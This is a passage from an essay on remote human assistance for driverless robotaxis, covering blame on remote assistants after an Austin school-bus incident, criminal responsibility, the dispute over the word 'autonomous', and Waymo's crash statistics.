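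The Austin case is closer to the Therac-25 in this respect. The NTSB disclosed the assistant's wrong answer seven weeks after the event, by which time Waymo had already recalled its software over earlier school bus violations. There was no crash, the board did not name the assistant, and nobody outside the company could see the person at the screen. A remote assistant is harder to blame publicly than a driver whose face appears in a video of the crash.

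Remote assistants are easier to blame privately. Waymo, for example, decertifies an assistant immediately after a mistake. May Mobility counsels its assistants after a badly handled session and dismisses them if the problem persists or is serious enough. A company needs to be able to discipline its assistants, but doing so can close a case too early. If the company retrains one assistant and leaves a confusing question on everybody's screen, that assistant has protected the technology, in Elish's sense, by taking the blame for it.

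The concept fits the Austin assistant only partly. If the picture was clear, "No" was an avoidable mistake and the assistant deserves some blame. But the assistant did not write the question, decide how much the car would rely on one answer, or choose to keep the cars running near school buses. It is fair to hold the assistant responsible for the answer, but the people who designed the procedure are responsible for letting a single answer release the car.

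Criminal law would need a similar distinction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, not just having helped to cause an event. In Tempe, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver, who had neglected a clear duty to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A prosecutor would have a much weaker case against an assistant who looked at the picture for a few seconds and misread it.

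An assistant accused of a mistake needs the evidence to respond. The company should preserve the video as it appeared on the assistant's screen, the exact question, and the software's estimate, and give the assistant access to all of it. Otherwise, only the employer, who may also be at fault, has a complete record of the mistake.

### The dispute over the word "autonomous"

The companies insist that human help does not make their vehicles less autonomous. McNamara calls Waymo's system "fully autonomous" because the ADS makes all the real-time driving decisions. Motional describes its assistants as support rather than "a substitute for autonomy capability or as a failsafe". Tesla says its ADS can drive safely in common and uncommon situations without remote help, although it is the only company whose staff may take over the steering.

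The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says that cars that often need help still "rely heavily on human intervention", whoever is steering. The companies should find it hard to dispute the office's practical conclusion that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than a car with a safety driver, who can correct a bad answer on the spot.

Koopman is more concerned with accountability. He claims that all robotaxis have remote drivers, which stretches the usual definition of driving but draws attention to people whose decisions can cause a crash. In his article on the school buses, he holds Waymo to the standard of a human driver and asks why it has not faced the consequences a human driver would. One reader replied that robotaxis might be worse than people in a few rare situations and still save many lives overall. Even if that is true, it does not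 justify leaving a known fault uncorrected while children are boarding.

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, doubts that automation removes human error. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she argued that it moves the error from the driver to the people who write the software. She regarded stopping when uncertain as an important safety feature, but pointed out that stopped cars block streets and emergency vehicles. San Francisco officials, she noted, had questioned how well the companies' remote centres and field teams dealt with stopped cars. She considers the people who support the cars a necessary part of the system, which she thinks needs to be judged as a whole.

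SAE's J3016, the industry's own taxonomy, supports the critics' objection to the word "autonomous." It advises against using the term for driving automation, on the grounds that even the most advanced systems do not govern themselves, and says that a system that depends on outside communication for important functions is better described as cooperative. By that standard, a car that waits at a dark traffic light for a person's confirmation is cooperative while it waits, even though nobody else is driving it.

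Whether remote assistance counts as oversight does not determine whether the cars are safe. McNamara reports that over Waymo's first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own, but the difference is large and covers a large distance. Remote assistants were available during those miles, so the figure describes the cars and the assistants together. It does not show how safe the cars would be if the assistants answered more slowly, gave worse answers or did not answer at all.
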